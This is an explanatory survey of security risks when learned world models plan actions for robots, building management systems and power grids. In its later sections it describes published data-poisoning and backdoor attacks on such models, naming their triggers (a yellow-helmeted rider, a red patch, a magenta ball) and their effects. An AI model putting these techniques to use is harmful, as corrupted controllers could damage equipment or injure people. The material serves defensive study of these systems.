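# Cybersecurity risks of AI world models in robots, building management and electricity grids

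## What a world model is and how it comes to control equipment

A world model is a learned model that represents the state of an environment and predicts how that state changes under given actions. For example, it can take a camera image of a robot arm beside a cup, along with a proposed arm movement, and predict where the arm and cup will be a moment later. The "world" can be small. Live Science's *'World models' are the future of AI, but how do they work?* mentions a warehouse and a video game, and a heated building or a regional power network could also be one.

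The idea of a world model predates the technology. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that living things carry "working models" of their surroundings and try out actions on these models before acting. Richard Sutton's Dyna system combined a learned model, planning and acting in one loop in 1990. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, traces this history. The current wave of work dates from 2018, when David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside its own learned simulation and then moved it to the actual environment.

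Engineers want world models because trying an action in prediction costs far less than trying it on a robot, a boiler or a transformer. Relying on predictions also creates the risk, because a false prediction has physical effects once equipment acts on it. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the security problem as whether a corrupted model "makes a dangerous future appear safe".

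### What the model computes

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, write the definition in two steps. An encoder e turns the history h of measurements and past actions into an internal state:

z(k) = e(h(k))

This z is the latent state, a compressed numerical description of the environment at step k. The model then takes the latent state and a candidate action a, and returns probabilities for the next latent state, the next observation o, the reward r and a safety cost c:

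p( z(k+1), o(k+1), r(k), c(k) | z(k), a(k) )

A world model can use each state it predicts as the input to its next prediction, producing a chain of predicted steps called a rollout. Real systems often leave out one or more of these outputs.

The latent state can leave out details of the physical state that matter for safety. Wang and colleagues warn that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward yet differ in something the system needs to tell a safe action from an unsafe one. In their hypothetical example, a robot approaches a half-hidden obstacle. If the latent state no longer represents the obstacle, every rollout through that spot shows a clear path, and the robot may detect the obstacle too late to stop.

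### Predicting pictures or predicting states

Generative world models predict what a camera would see. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates each new frame of a scene in response to a user's actions, and NVIDIA's Cosmos generates video for robotics and driving. *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models* (Tran, 2026) describes the assumption behind them, which is that a model that generates the next frame accurately enough should also learn the structure of the world.

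Other models, such as Meta's V-JEPA 2, predict only a latent description of what comes next, without generating an image. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained the model's encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, hiding parts of each clip and making the network predict the latent description of the missing parts. They then froze the encoder and trained a smaller predictor on under 62 hours of robot-arm recordings to learn how the arm's movements change the scene. They chose latent prediction so that the model would focus on what is predictable, such as a moving object's path, and ignore unpredictable detail, such as the exact position of every blade of grass.

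Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) trained TD-MPC2 on 104 simulated control tasks to predict rewards and long-run returns. It has no decoder, so it cannot turn a latent state back into an image or a sensor reading. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still counts TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control, though its reliability in deployment remains an open problem.

Dreamer falls between generative and latent world models. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) run its rollouts purely in latent states, but they also train the network to reconstruct its inputs, which forces the latent state to keep information about them. Hansen and colleagues call Dreamer generative, although in use it works like a latent model. NVIDIA's newer Cosmos 3 is also hard to classify, because one network can generate video, predict the effects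 of actions or propose actions.

The choice of world model affects planning speed. Assran and colleagues planned robot movements on one graphics card with V-JEPA 2 and with their own adaptation of Cosmos. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds per action and Cosmos took four minutes. V-JEPA 2 also succeeded in 80% of attempts to pick up a cup and place it elsewhere, while Cosmos succeeded in none. Each task had only ten trials, and nobody had reported using Cosmos for robot control before, so the results are better evidence about computing time than about what generative models such as Cosmos can do.

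A world model is easier to check when it predicts images. An engineer watching a predicted video may notice a cup passing through a table, although a realistic video can still hide physical errors. V-JEPA 2's latent state for a single frame is a block of 16 × 16 × 1,408 numbers, about 360,000 in all, and nobody can tell by looking at them that an obstacle is missing.

### One control cycle

The V-JEPA 2 robot shows how a prediction becomes a movement. A camera photographs the table, and the encoder turns the picture into a latent state. The encoder does the same with a picture of the goal, such as the cup in its new place. The planner, the component that chooses actions, draws 800 candidate actions at random, and the world model predicts the latent state each would lead to. The planner scores each candidate by the distance between its predicted state and the goal state, keeps the closest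 ones, and draws a new batch around them. It refines the choice this way ten times. The arm carries out the resulting action, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle starts again.

Those rollouts were one step long. In general the method, called model predictive control, plans several steps ahead with a model, carries out only the first action, and then plans again from a fresh measurement. It works with hand-written equations as well as with learned models. In words, the planner looks for the sequence of actions with the highest predicted total reward over a fixed number of steps H, usually counting later rewards for less. As a formula, lightly adapted from Hansen and colleagues:

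choose a(k), …, a(k+H) to maximise
E[ R(s(k), a(k)) + γ R(s(k+1), a(k+1)) + … + γ^H R(s(k+H), a(k+H)) ]

Here s is the state (replaced by z in a latent model), R is the reward, γ is a discount factor no greater than 1, and E is the average over the possible outcomes that the model predicts. Engineers who use costs instead of rewards minimise the same sum. Only the first state in the sum is based on a measurement, and the model predicts the rest. The sum also leaves out rewards after step H, so TD-MPC2 adds a learned estimate of them.

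A world model can shape behaviour without a planner at run time. Dreamer uses rollouts, which are sequences of experience imagined by its world model, to train a second network, the actor, which then picks actions "without lookahead planning". Wang and colleagues point out that the actor can keep biases it learned from this imagined experience even after the system stops consulting the model's predictions. Developers also use some world models only to test other controllers, and these models issue no commands.

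### A room as a worked example

Let d(k) be the number of degrees by which a room is too warm at step k, and let u(k) be the push from the heating or cooling, negative for cooling. Suppose a model has learned from the room's records that

d(k+1) = 0.9 d(k) + u(k)

Left alone, the room loses a tenth of its excess warmth at each step. The planner looks one step ahead and minimises d² + 0.5u², using the value of d at the next step. The first term penalises discomfort and the second penalises energy use. The room is now 2 degrees too warm, and the equipment has three settings.

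| Setting u | Predicted next d | Discomfort | Energy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 3.24 | 0 | 3.24 |
| −1 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 1.14 |
| −1.8 | 0 | 0 | 1.62 | 1.62 |

The planner picks −1. The strongest setting would bring the room exactly to its target, but under this weighting the last 0.8 degrees are not worth the energy. (With a free choice of u, the planner would settle on −1.2, at a cost of 1.08.)

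If the model's prediction was right, the thermometer now reads 0.8. The planner compares its options again. This time doing nothing carries a penalty of 0.52, against 0.58 for another −1, so the planner turns the cooling off. If someone had left a door open and the thermometer read 1.6 instead, the planner would have kept cooling. Planning again at every step lets the planner respond to such changes, but only if the thermometer is accurate.

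The model's prediction errors grow over a rollout. If the model had learned 0.95 where the true figure is 0.9, then with the cooling off, its first prediction would be wrong by 0.1 degrees and its tenth by 0.5. Assran and colleagues report that V-JEPA 2's predictions also become less accurate as rollouts get longer.

### Simulators, digital twins and policies

An engineer could have calculated the 0.9 in the room example from the insulation and the volume of air. That would be a hand-built physical simulator, whereas a world model estimates the figure from recorded data. Learning from data avoids much manual modelling, but *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) lists the absence of formal guarantees first among the recurring limits of world models. An engineer can also state the conditions under which a physical simulator's equations hold, while a world model's accuracy depends on how well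 its training data cover the situation at hand, which is harder to specify.

A digital twin is a virtual copy of one particular asset that live data keeps up to date. *From Digital Twins to World Models* (2026) describes twins as physics-based replicas with two-way synchronisation. A twin of the room would track that room's actual radiator and current temperature, while a world model might also apply to other rooms. A system can be both if the twin uses a learned model to make its predictions.

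A policy maps observations directly to actions. One example is the rule "If the room is more than one degree too warm, cool by 1". Another is Octo, a robot network that Assran and colleagues used for comparison. It takes camera images and a picture of the goal and outputs movements, without explicitly predicting their effects.

Researchers dispute all of these boundaries. *WorldFoundry* (November 2026) described the field as still lacking "a precise and shared conceptual foundation". *A Step Toward World Models* (2025) compares rival definitions. NVIDIA's includes generating video, while Hafner and colleagues stress predicting the effects of actions in latent form. OpenAI called its video generator Sora a "world simulator", but Yunzhu Li, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Live Science that Sora does not qualify. He said it trained on video without action labels, so it cannot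 predict what a different action would have led to.

The dispute affects how to read the security evidence. Liu and colleagues count robot policies as containing an implicit world model, so for them an attack on such a policy can be relevant to world-model security. Wang and colleagues require a component that predicts the consequences of actions, and they grade related research by how directly it bears on such a component. Their test is safer here because a successful attack on a policy shows only that the policy is vulnerable. Experiments are needed to determine whether a planner working from rollouts would fail in the same way.

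### Operational technology and who gives the command

The control cycle ends in operational technology, the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. The US standards agency's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (NIST, 2023) includes industrial controls, building automation, transport systems and electronic door access in this category. A building management system is the operational technology that runs a building's heating, cooling, ventilation, lighting and often its doors. Grid operators use similar systems to collect readings from remote sites and send commands back.

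These systems are layered, with sensors and motors at the bottom, then local controllers, then the supervisory systems that operators watch, and business networks at the top. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, places predictive machine learning mostly in the operational layers and language models mostly in the business ones. A world model that plans for a plant would probably sit at the supervisory level and send targets to simpler controllers.

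The effect of a bad prediction depends on what checks the model's output before it reaches those controllers. In advisory use, a person approves the model's proposal before the equipment acts on it, while in closed-loop use the proposal goes straight to the equipment. (Control engineers use "closed loop" more broadly, for any system whose output feeds back into its input, including an ordinary thermostat.) *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models* (Parmar, 2026) similarly distinguishes models inside a planning loop, whose errors turn directly into physical actions, from video generators whose output goes to people or other software.

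CISA advises operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, citing safety and delays. It also warns that staff who rely on AI can misread its output and lose the skill to run the plant by hand. Human approval adds little protection when staff cannot judge what the AI proposes.

### Local data, and why secrecy comes later

Developers rarely train a large model from scratch for each site. They usually fine-tune one that has already learned from broad data, training it further on a smaller, more specific set. Meta's team did something similar when it added 62 hours of robot recordings to a million hours of video. Their robot then worked in two laboratories that had supplied no training data, although the team tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. Plants may need more adaptation. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* argues that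 physical systems keep changing and that a fixed training set may never include the rare faults that matter most. Fine-tuning on local data also builds any errors in that data into the model.

Office IT security often puts keeping information secret first, but in operational technology, NIST usually puts safety first and ranks integrity and availability ahead of confidentiality. Integrity means that readings and commands are correct, and availability means that the system works when someone needs it. A stranger who learns a room's temperature does little immediate harm, whereas a forged reading or a frozen controller can damage machinery or injure someone. Switching off a suspect controller may also be dangerous if a process depends on it, so NIST recommends designs that can move from full automation to closer operator involvement and then to manual operation. CISA likewise asks for a way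 to return to conventional automation or manual control wherever AI runs a process.

Confidentiality still matters, because network diagrams and safety documents stay valuable to an attacker for years. Individual readings of voltage, pressure and flow rate reveal less and soon go out of date, but CISA warns that a model trained on them may retain them in statistical form for much longer.

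## What an attacker can reach once a world model is installed

A world model adds files, data stores, network links and suppliers to a system. An attacker could use any of them to alter the system's behaviour or copy information from it. Security researchers call all such points of entry the attack surface.

Parmar lists six layers in a typical working system: an encoder, a dynamics model that predicts the next latent state, modules that predict reward and the end of a task, an engine that produces rollouts, a policy that turns rollouts into actions, and a memory of past episodes. Besides this software, an installation has sensors, an update channel, often a link to a cloud service, and an interface to the equipment. The table below covers both the software and these other components, and groups Parmar's rollout engine and policy together as the planner. Access differs from site to site,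 so the second column describes a typical arrangement.

| Part | Who normally has access | What an attacker could change or learn | Possible physical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor feeds | Maintenance staff, network administrators, anyone near an exposed sensor | Change readings or the scene in front of a camera; learn when people are present | Cooling stays off in a hot room |
| Encoder | The model's supplier, engineers who load model files | Change how readings become a latent state | A robot's planner has no record of an obstacle, and the arm hits it |
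| Dynamics model | The supplier, the team that fine-tunes the model | Change the predicted effect of an action; learn how the plant responds | A grid planner underestimates the load on a line and overloads it |
| Scoring of outcomes | Site engineers who set targets and weights | Change what counts as cheap or dangerous; learn the operator's priorities | Machinery runs too hard and wears out early |
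| Planner | The software supplier, control engineers | Change which actions it compares and how far ahead it looks | A safe option drops out, or a command comes too late |
| Memory and logs | Operators, analysts, logging software | Insert false experience or delete records; learn daily routines | Retraining builds the false experience into later commands |
| Update channel | The supplier, the company that integrated the system | Replace models or settings at many sites at once | The same fault appears in a whole fleet of robots |
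| Cloud link | The cloud host, the supplier's remote staff | Alter or delay the model's answers; copy plant data | Equipment acts on an outdated command |
| Interface to equipment | Control engineers, the planner's own account | Send commands directly or change limits | A motor starts, a breaker opens or a door unlocks |

The damage alone rarely shows where an attack began. If a robot arm hits a glass door, someone may have put a sticker in front of the camera, replaced the encoder's file or sent the motor command directly. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo et al., 2026) therefore classifies attacks by the first part that the attacker directly corrupts. The entry point is the robot's surroundings if the camera correctly reads a malicious sign and the model obeys it, but it is the sensor if the attacker distorts the image itself.

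Equipment normally accepts whatever comes through its update channel. *From bits to atoms* (2026) describes how a cloud update delivers a new model that then runs locally. An attacker can use this route to change the equipment's behaviour without touching a sensor or motor. Accidental errors, such as corrupted packages and incompatible versions, also arrive through this channel, so a fault after an update is weak evidence of an attack.

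A building owner who rented a world model could check each of its proposals, but not the data used to train it. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026) analyses a robot whose operator is in the same position, because the robot gets its plans from a language model in the cloud. The paper treats the model's output as untrusted, and it leaves poisoned training data out of scope because the operator controls neither the data nor the weights.

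### Who the attacker might be

Parmar sorts attackers by what they can reach, what they know and what they want, which gives five profiles:

- A white-box attacker has the model's weights and design, and can calculate which small change to an input does the most damage.
- A grey-box attacker can send queries to the model and knows part of its design. Enough queries may yield a usable copy.
- A black-box attacker knows nothing about the model's internals and reaches only its inputs, for example by placing an object in view of a camera.
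- An insider can reach the training data and stored models, and could plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.
- A supply-chain attacker tampers with public training data or with a base model before the site's own supplier receives it.

Real attackers may differ in their knowledge and access. Parmar assumes insiders have complete knowledge, but a contractor might be able to edit a plant's logs without understanding the model. Someone who steals the weights from a supplier becomes a white-box attacker without visiting the site.

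The profiles help in judging experiments, because an attack that needs the model's weights is harder to carry out than one that needs a sticker. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) and *TRAP* (Duan, Zhang and Luo, 2026), two of the studies closest to this subject, both assume white-box access. Duan and colleagues call the assumption realistic for open-source systems. It is less obviously realistic for a plant that has fine-tuned a public model on private data, because an attacker could study the public version but would still need to find out whether the attack works on the fine-tuned one.

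### Seven properties to protect

Liu and colleagues argue that confidentiality, integrity and availability are not enough to secure a world model. They add seven properties, because a model can make dangerous predictions even when every file is exactly what the supplier delivered.

| Property | What it requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| State integrity | The represented present matches the real one | The room is 2 degrees too warm, but a forged reading puts it on target, so the cooling stays off |
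| Dynamics fidelity | Predicted changes follow real physics and real causes | The model has learned that cooling has no effect, so the planner picks the cheapest setting, off |
| Affordance correctness | The model correctly identifies what this equipment can safely do with this object | A gripper squeezes a wine glass as hard as a tin |
| Constraint compliance | Predicted and executed actions obey the safety rules | A plan saves energy by closing a laboratory vent that must stay open |
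| Trajectory-ranking integrity | Dangerous futures do not outrank safe ones | The planner predicts a collision correctly but still gives that route the best score |
| Uncertainty calibration | The model is not confident when it is wrong | A grid model forecasts its first extreme heatwave with its usual confidence |
| Feedback provenance | Logs, maps and memories come from traceable, trusted sources | Someone inserts invented operating records, and the next retraining uses them |

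The ranking of settings can be wrong even when every prediction is right. In the room example, the −1 setting ranked first with a cost of 1.14, including an energy penalty of 0.5u², against 3.24 for doing nothing. If an attacker changes the 0.5 to 2.7, the cost of the −1 setting rises to 0.64 + 2.7 = 3.34, so doing nothing ranks first. The predicted temperatures stay the same, so an engineer who checked only those would find no error.

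Comparing that setting with an approved copy would reveal the change. The same check would not detect false physics that a model had learned from bad data, because the approved copy would contain the same error.

Liu and colleagues pair the properties with a life cycle of seven stages. Developers first collect data and train the model. In operation, the system turns current inputs into a state, predicts futures, evaluates them to choose an action, carries out the action and records the result. The last stage covers long-term additions such as memory, outside tools and software updates. An investigator can use the stages to identify where an attack entered and the properties to identify what it damaged. For example, a forged temperature enters when the system forms its state and damages state integrity. If the system saves the reading and later trains on it, the forgery also damages feedback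 provenance and can continue to affect the system after the attacker loses access to the thermometer.

### One cooling unit, three controllers

Suppose the cooling runs on the simple rule from the previous section, which lowers the temperature by one degree whenever the room is more than one degree too warm. An attacker can forge the thermometer reading, change the rule or command the equipment directly. An engineer can read the rule in a few seconds and compare it with the original.

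A learned policy replaces the rule with a neural network, which nobody can check by reading it. The earlier attacks still apply, and the attacker can also corrupt the training data or the weights, or look for an adversarial input, which is an input altered slightly to make a model err.

A world-model planner gives an attacker more to target, including its predictions and the way it scores them. It may also take in more data that an attacker could forge, such as weather forecasts, electricity prices and occupancy. But engineers can check its predictions against measurements, which gives them a warning they wouldn't get from a policy that makes no predictions. If the planner predicted 0.8 degrees and the thermometer shows 1.6, something is wrong with the model, the room or the reading.

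The planner's wider choice of actions can also make the same forgery more harmful. Suppose the room is on target, but a forged reading shows it as 4 degrees too warm. The rule cools the room by 1 degree. The planner, using the same costs and three settings as in the earlier example (0, −1 and −1.8), cools it by 1.8 degrees.

In practice, the comparison can favor either type of controller. In *Vulnerability of Building Energy Management against Targeted False Data Injection Attacks*, Ge, Norouzi and colleagues (2023) simulated a five-room commercial building under model predictive control and under a proportional-integral (PI) controller, a conventional type that reacts to the gap between the measured and target temperatures. They fed both controllers false readings from one room, which were off by up to 5 degrees and chosen to overwork the heat pump.

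Under predictive control, three months of the attack cut the pump's estimated life from 15 years to 13.2. Under PI control, that estimate did not change, but one room's valve operated 980 times instead of 33. The predictive controller protected the valves because it could adjust them only once every five minutes. Even under attack, it kept the three rooms with published results closer to their targets than the PI controller did without an attack.

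The attack damaged different equipment depending on the controller, and neither controller was safer in every respect. Because the predictive controller used hand-written physical equations, the experiment shows how planning ahead changes the effects of an attack, but not how using a learned model would change them.

### What is inherited, enlarged or specific

Forged readings, stolen passwords and tampered messages threaten all three controllers. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 96 papers, makes a similar distinction for robots between the sensor spoofing and insecure communication they already faced and the problems that large AI models add, such as poisoned context and compromised model components. The review covers language, vision-language and vision-language-action models, so it is only indirect evidence about world models.

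Installing a world model can also worsen existing weaknesses. CISA notes that some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work, and that AI can open new attack paths from the internet. Training also encourages operators to gather scattered plant data in one place, where an intruder could use it to plan more precise damage. Retraining adds another opening because, unlike a fixed rule, a retrained model can change when its data changes, without anyone editing it.

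The weaknesses specific to world models are in how they predict futures and how those futures are ranked. Zhang and colleagues attacked four Dreamer-style agents on 20 simulated tasks. Attacks on the agents' value estimates, latent states or predicted dynamics could do as much damage as direct attacks on the choice of action. Testing only the final action network could therefore miss other ways to cause the same failure.

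Duan and colleagues explain that a planner ranks candidates against each other, so a disturbance that shifts all their scores equally does not change its choice. If 10 were added to every cost in the room example, −1 would still win. They found that attacks on a single prediction often fade over a rollout, so they targeted the few highest-scoring futures. They tested this in simulation on DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2. The TD-MPC2 results are more direct evidence about planners, because Dreamer's actor does not compare rollouts when it chooses an action.

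A world model can also serve as a safety checker that approves or blocks another controller's actions. Liu and colleagues describe a robot whose checker receives a corrupted view of a glass door, wrongly predicts a clear path and approves the movement. If the checker and the controller share a camera, one corrupted scene can mislead both.

### Does the addition matter?

Liu and colleagues say that prediction creates "a new security boundary", because corrupted data can affect physical equipment through the model's predictions. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) calls the world model "a potentially high-leverage attack surface" for the same reason, but adds that security evaluation is at an early stage. Liu, Guo and colleagues argue that an attacker may not need to break into a motor controller if false information can lead the model to issue the harmful command itself.

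The opposing argument is that attackers have easier options. An intruder who can already log in as an operator can send commands directly, and has little reason to study a world model's latent states. Dragos' *Launched*, which summarises the industrial security company's 2026 review of its field data, reports poor separation between office and control networks in 81% of assessments. Of all the incidents Dragos has ever responded to, 73% involved compromised credentials for a VPN (an encrypted remote connection) or a jump host (a gateway computer into the control network). In 56% of its penetration tests, the testers misused legitimate tools already on the network without setting off an alert. These are one company's cases, so they may not represent industry as a whole.

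The two arguments are compatible, and a world model can make the easier route even easier. Dragos' *OT Cybersecurity Lessons Learned from the Frontlines* reports that outside service providers had introduced entry points into victims' networks. A supplier that needs remote access to maintain a world model is another such provider. For many sites, the supplier's remote login may be a more urgent risk than any attack on the model's predictions.

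Attacking the model makes more sense for someone who lacks that login, such as a supply-chain attacker or a person who can reach only a sensor. It could also suit an intruder who wants the damage to continue after the operator changes the passwords, though tampering with conventional control software can also outlast a password change.

*What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) takes a third position, attributing many failures to mismatches between an AI system's decisions and the physical world that neither AI security nor conventional security explains alone. An action that is safe in one physical state can be harmful in another, and a series of individually safe actions can lead to danger. Similarly, the simulated heat pump wore out early even though the predictive controller stayed within its permitted settings throughout, so blocking forbidden commands would not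 have prevented the wear.

The surveys by Parmar, by Liu and colleagues and by Liu, Guo and colleagues report no attack on a world model running deployed equipment. The last survey lists 58 attack records, mostly about perception and action interfaces, and warns that such counts reflect research attention rather than how often attacks happen. The lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety, partly because few operators could detect an attack. Dragos' *OT Threat Landscape 2026* estimates that fewer than 10% of operational technology networks worldwide have meaningful monitoring. Dragos sells such monitoring, so it has a commercial interest in a low figure, but an operator who keeps no record of network traffic or of the model's predictions would struggle to tell an attack from an ordinary fault.

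## Corrupting the data and model files a system learns from

An attacker can compromise a world model before it controls any equipment. They can alter the local records a site uses for fine-tuning, tamper with a model file from a supplier, or make one world model generate faulty training data for another system. The equipment may not malfunction until months later.

Researchers have tested these attacks on world models only in simulators and on recorded or generated video. Some of the evidence below comes instead from language models that give robots commands and from simple controllers calculated from data.

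### Altered local data

A robot or plant that keeps learning stores records called transitions, each holding a state, the action taken and the state that followed. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) studies an attacker who can rewrite some of these records, for instance through a compromised logging service or an insider's account. The paper's attack, SWAAP, changes only the recorded next state. In the room example, the record might still show a room 2 degrees too warm and a cooling setting of −1, but give the next reading as 0.9 instead of 0.8.

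The attacker first searches for a harmful world model, one whose predictions stay close to the truth but lead the planner to poor actions. The attacker then alters transitions in the training data so that ordinary fine-tuning moves the victim's model towards the harmful one. Hu and colleagues mainly attacked TD-MPC2, which they pretrained on a million clean transitions and fine-tuned on 5,000 more. The attacker could alter up to 10% of the fine-tuning transitions, which is 500, or about one in 2,000 of all the training data.

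The table gives the average return (the total reward in one attempt at a task) for four of the 12 simulated tasks. Higher returns are better, but they are not comparable between tasks. For the last column, Hu and colleagues installed the harmful model directly, which would require write access to the model file.

| Task | Clean data | Random alterations | SWAAP | Harmful model installed directly |
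|---|---|---|---|---|
| humanoid-walk | 868 | 826 | 775 | 307 |
| dog-run | 637 | 607 | 478 | 270 |
| cheetah-run | 838 | 830 | 806 | 389 |
| push | 1,784 | 1,476 | 1,641 | 1,464 |

SWAAP reduced the simulated dog's return by a quarter, the humanoid's by 11% and the cheetah's by only 4%. On the push task, random alterations did more harm than SWAAP's elaborate search. These settings favoured alterations that were hard to notice, and looser settings generally did more damage. When Hu and colleagues enlarged the fine-tuning set without altering more records, the attack weakened but still worked.

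The attacker in the main experiments knew the victim's design, weights and training method, and could collect clean data from the same environment. Hu and colleagues present this as a worst case and ran only a preliminary test of an attacker who knows less. SWAAP also worsens performance in general, rather than making a robot perform a particular harmful action.

### When false records guarantee instability

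An attacker who knows almost nothing about the equipment can still do serious damage by making large changes to the recorded data. Digge, Vanelli and colleagues prove this for linear controllers that engineers calculate directly from such data (*Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis*, 2026). These controllers are not world models, but the proof shows how false records can lead to unstable equipment.

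Suppose the real system follows

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k)

where x is the state, u is the control input, A describes how the state develops by itself and B describes the effect of the control. The designer knows neither A nor B, and uses the records to choose a gain K for the rule u(k) = K x(k). The controlled system then follows

x(k+1) = (A + BK) x(k)

The system's stability depends on the eigenvalues of A + BK, the factors by which its basic patterns of deviation multiply at each step. All deviations die out if every eigenvalue has a magnitude below 1, but some keep growing if any eigenvalue has a magnitude above 1.

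The attacker rewrites the recorded states so that they fit a false system, with A + δI in place of A. Here I is the identity matrix, so the change adds the same number δ to every eigenvalue. The attacker can do this without knowing A, B or the designer's method. The designer then chooses a K that makes the apparent system, A + δI + BK, stable. Let λ be an eigenvalue of the true controlled system and v the matching pattern of deviation (its eigenvector). Then

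(A + δI + BK) v = λv + δv = (λ + δ) v

The apparent eigenvalue is therefore λ + δ, and each true eigenvalue equals the apparent one minus δ. The designer has made sure that every apparent eigenvalue has a size below 1. If |δ| is at least 2, it follows that

|λ| ≥ |δ| − |λ + δ| > 2 − 1 = 1

Every true eigenvalue then has a size above 1, so the equipment is unstable whichever K the designer picked. When δ is below 2, stability depends on K. With δ = 1.5, aiming for an apparent eigenvalue of 0 gives a true one of −1.5, which is unstable, but aiming for 0.75 gives −0.75, which is stable.

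In the room example, A is 0.9 and B is 1. With δ = 2 the records suggest a coefficient of 2.9, so the designer sets the gain to −2.9, expecting to bring the room to its target in one step. In the real room,

d(k+1) = (0.9 − 2.9) d(k) = −2 d(k)

A room that starts 1 degree too warm becomes 2 degrees too cold, then 4 too warm, then 8 too cold. The proof leaves out the limits of real equipment. If the heating and cooling could each shift the room by at most 1.8 degrees per step, the swings would settle at just under a degree either side of the target, with the equipment running at full power at every step.

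A plausibility check on the learned coefficient would catch this attack. A coefficient of 2.9 means that a room left alone almost triples its excess warmth at each step, but real rooms drift towards the temperature of their surroundings. The same check works for any plant that settles by itself. The eigenvalues of such a plant have magnitudes below 1, so adding a δ of 2 or more always pushes them above 1 and makes the plant appear unstable.

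The check also limits subtler attacks on the room. If the engineer accepts only coefficients between 0 and 1, δ must lie between −0.9 and 0.1. A designer who aims to reach the target in one step then gets a true coefficient between −0.1 and 0.9. The room stays stable, but at worst the controller does almost nothing.

Other systems are harder to check. Engineers who calculate a controller directly from data don't estimate a model, so nobody sees an implausible coefficient unless someone calculates it separately. Digge and colleagues tested their attack on a simulated chemical reactor that is unstable without control, so an engineer could not reject the false records just because they describe an unstable plant. However, the false measurements grew far beyond the true ones after a few steps, which was a clue that the records were false.

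An engineer can't check a neural world model for tampering by reading a single coefficient, but can run a rollout with the heating and cooling off and see whether the predicted room behaves like a real one. This test would expose crude tampering, but it could easily miss SWAAP's alterations, which are close to the size of the model's ordinary errors.

### Data that plants a backdoor

An attacker can also plant a backdoor by altering training data. Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026), in *BadDreamer*, fine-tuned a driving world model on short clips, with four frames showing the road and the next four showing what happened. In a small share of the clips, they added an oncoming delivery rider with a yellow helmet to the first four frames but not the next four, so the model learned to predict that this rider would disappear.

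With 5% of the clips altered, the model erased the rider and the driving module carried on regardless in 86.2% of test cases. The same happened in 12.5% of cases with a model fine-tuned on clean clips. The altered model scored slightly better than the clean one on the usual measures of image quality and path accuracy, so ordinary validation did not reveal the problem. Similar objects sometimes triggered the same behaviour (24.6% for a rider in blue and 31.4% for a yellow bicycle), so a tester who tried many kinds of road user might have noticed it. Shuai and colleagues compared predicted paths with the correct response and did not let the system drive, even in simulation.

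Researchers have also poisoned the training data of heating controls and grid tools, which later sections cover.

### Model files from a supplier

A site that starts from a supplier's model also depends on the supplier's file being safe. A model file can run hidden code when someone loads it, and researchers have found such files on public model-sharing platforms. Scanners and safer file formats already address this danger. But *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) points out that they do not detect harmful behaviour stored in the weights, which looks like any other ability of the model until an input triggers it.

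A backdoor in a world model is harder to exploit than one in a policy, because the world model does not choose the action. The customer may add a planner or train a new actor to do that. The attack in *When the World Lies* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) gets round this with a trigger, usually a red patch in the camera image, that makes the encoder produce a latent state the attacker has prepared. From that state, the altered model predicts good results for the attacker's chosen action and bad results for the others, so the customer's own planner or actor selects the harmful action.

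The researchers tested the attack on DreamerV3 and on LeWorldModel, a latent world model that works with a planner. The attacker supplied only the world model, and the customer trained or ran the controller on clean data. A simulated walker that used the altered DreamerV3 scored 961 normally and 42 when the patch appeared. The patch made no difference with a clean model. On an arm-reaching task with LeWorldModel, the patch cut the success rate from 78% to about 11%.

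The backdoor sometimes reduced normal performance too. A four-legged robot scored 519 without the trigger, against 697 with a clean model. A customer could notice this drop only with a clean model for comparison. Riaño and colleagues also compared four altered DreamerV3 files with seven clean ones on checks a customer would normally run, such as prediction error. One altered file fell outside the normal range and the other three fell within it.

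In *TrojanWorld*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a magenta ball in the scene as the trigger. The altered systems kept at least 98.8% of their normal performance when the ball was absent. The robot could continue the attacker's chosen action after the ball had gone, whereas the effect that Riaño and colleagues produced largely ended once the patch was gone. However, Huang and colleagues assumed an easier target, because the customer in their scenario keeps the supplier's planner or actor instead of training a new one.

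Both studies took place in simulators. Huang and colleagues call their trigger physical because the ball is an object in the scene and not an edit to the image, but the scene itself is simulated. Riaño and colleagues did not test whether a printed patch would work in front of a real camera. (The next section covers attacks that need no access to training.)

A supplier may also deliver an adapter, a small add-on file that changes how a large model behaves. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people share adapters without formal review and that adapter weights are hard to inspect for hidden behaviour. *From Prompt to Physical Action* (2026) considers a compromised adapter in a language model that writes robot commands. The commands are normal until a chosen phrase appears in the input.

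Engineers often quantise a model, which means storing its numbers less precisely so that it runs on smaller hardware. In *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026), a malicious adapter passed an audit at full precision and changed the model's decisions only after quantisation. The experiment used language models, but engineers should test the exact version they will install of any model that a robot or controller runs in compressed form.

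### Faulty data from one model to another

Developers use world models to generate training data because real recordings are expensive. Tran's examples are rare driving scenes and surgical video for training robots. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes one common method, in which a world model generates video of a robot doing a task, a further step estimates which movements would have produced the video, and a policy trains on both the video and the estimated movements.

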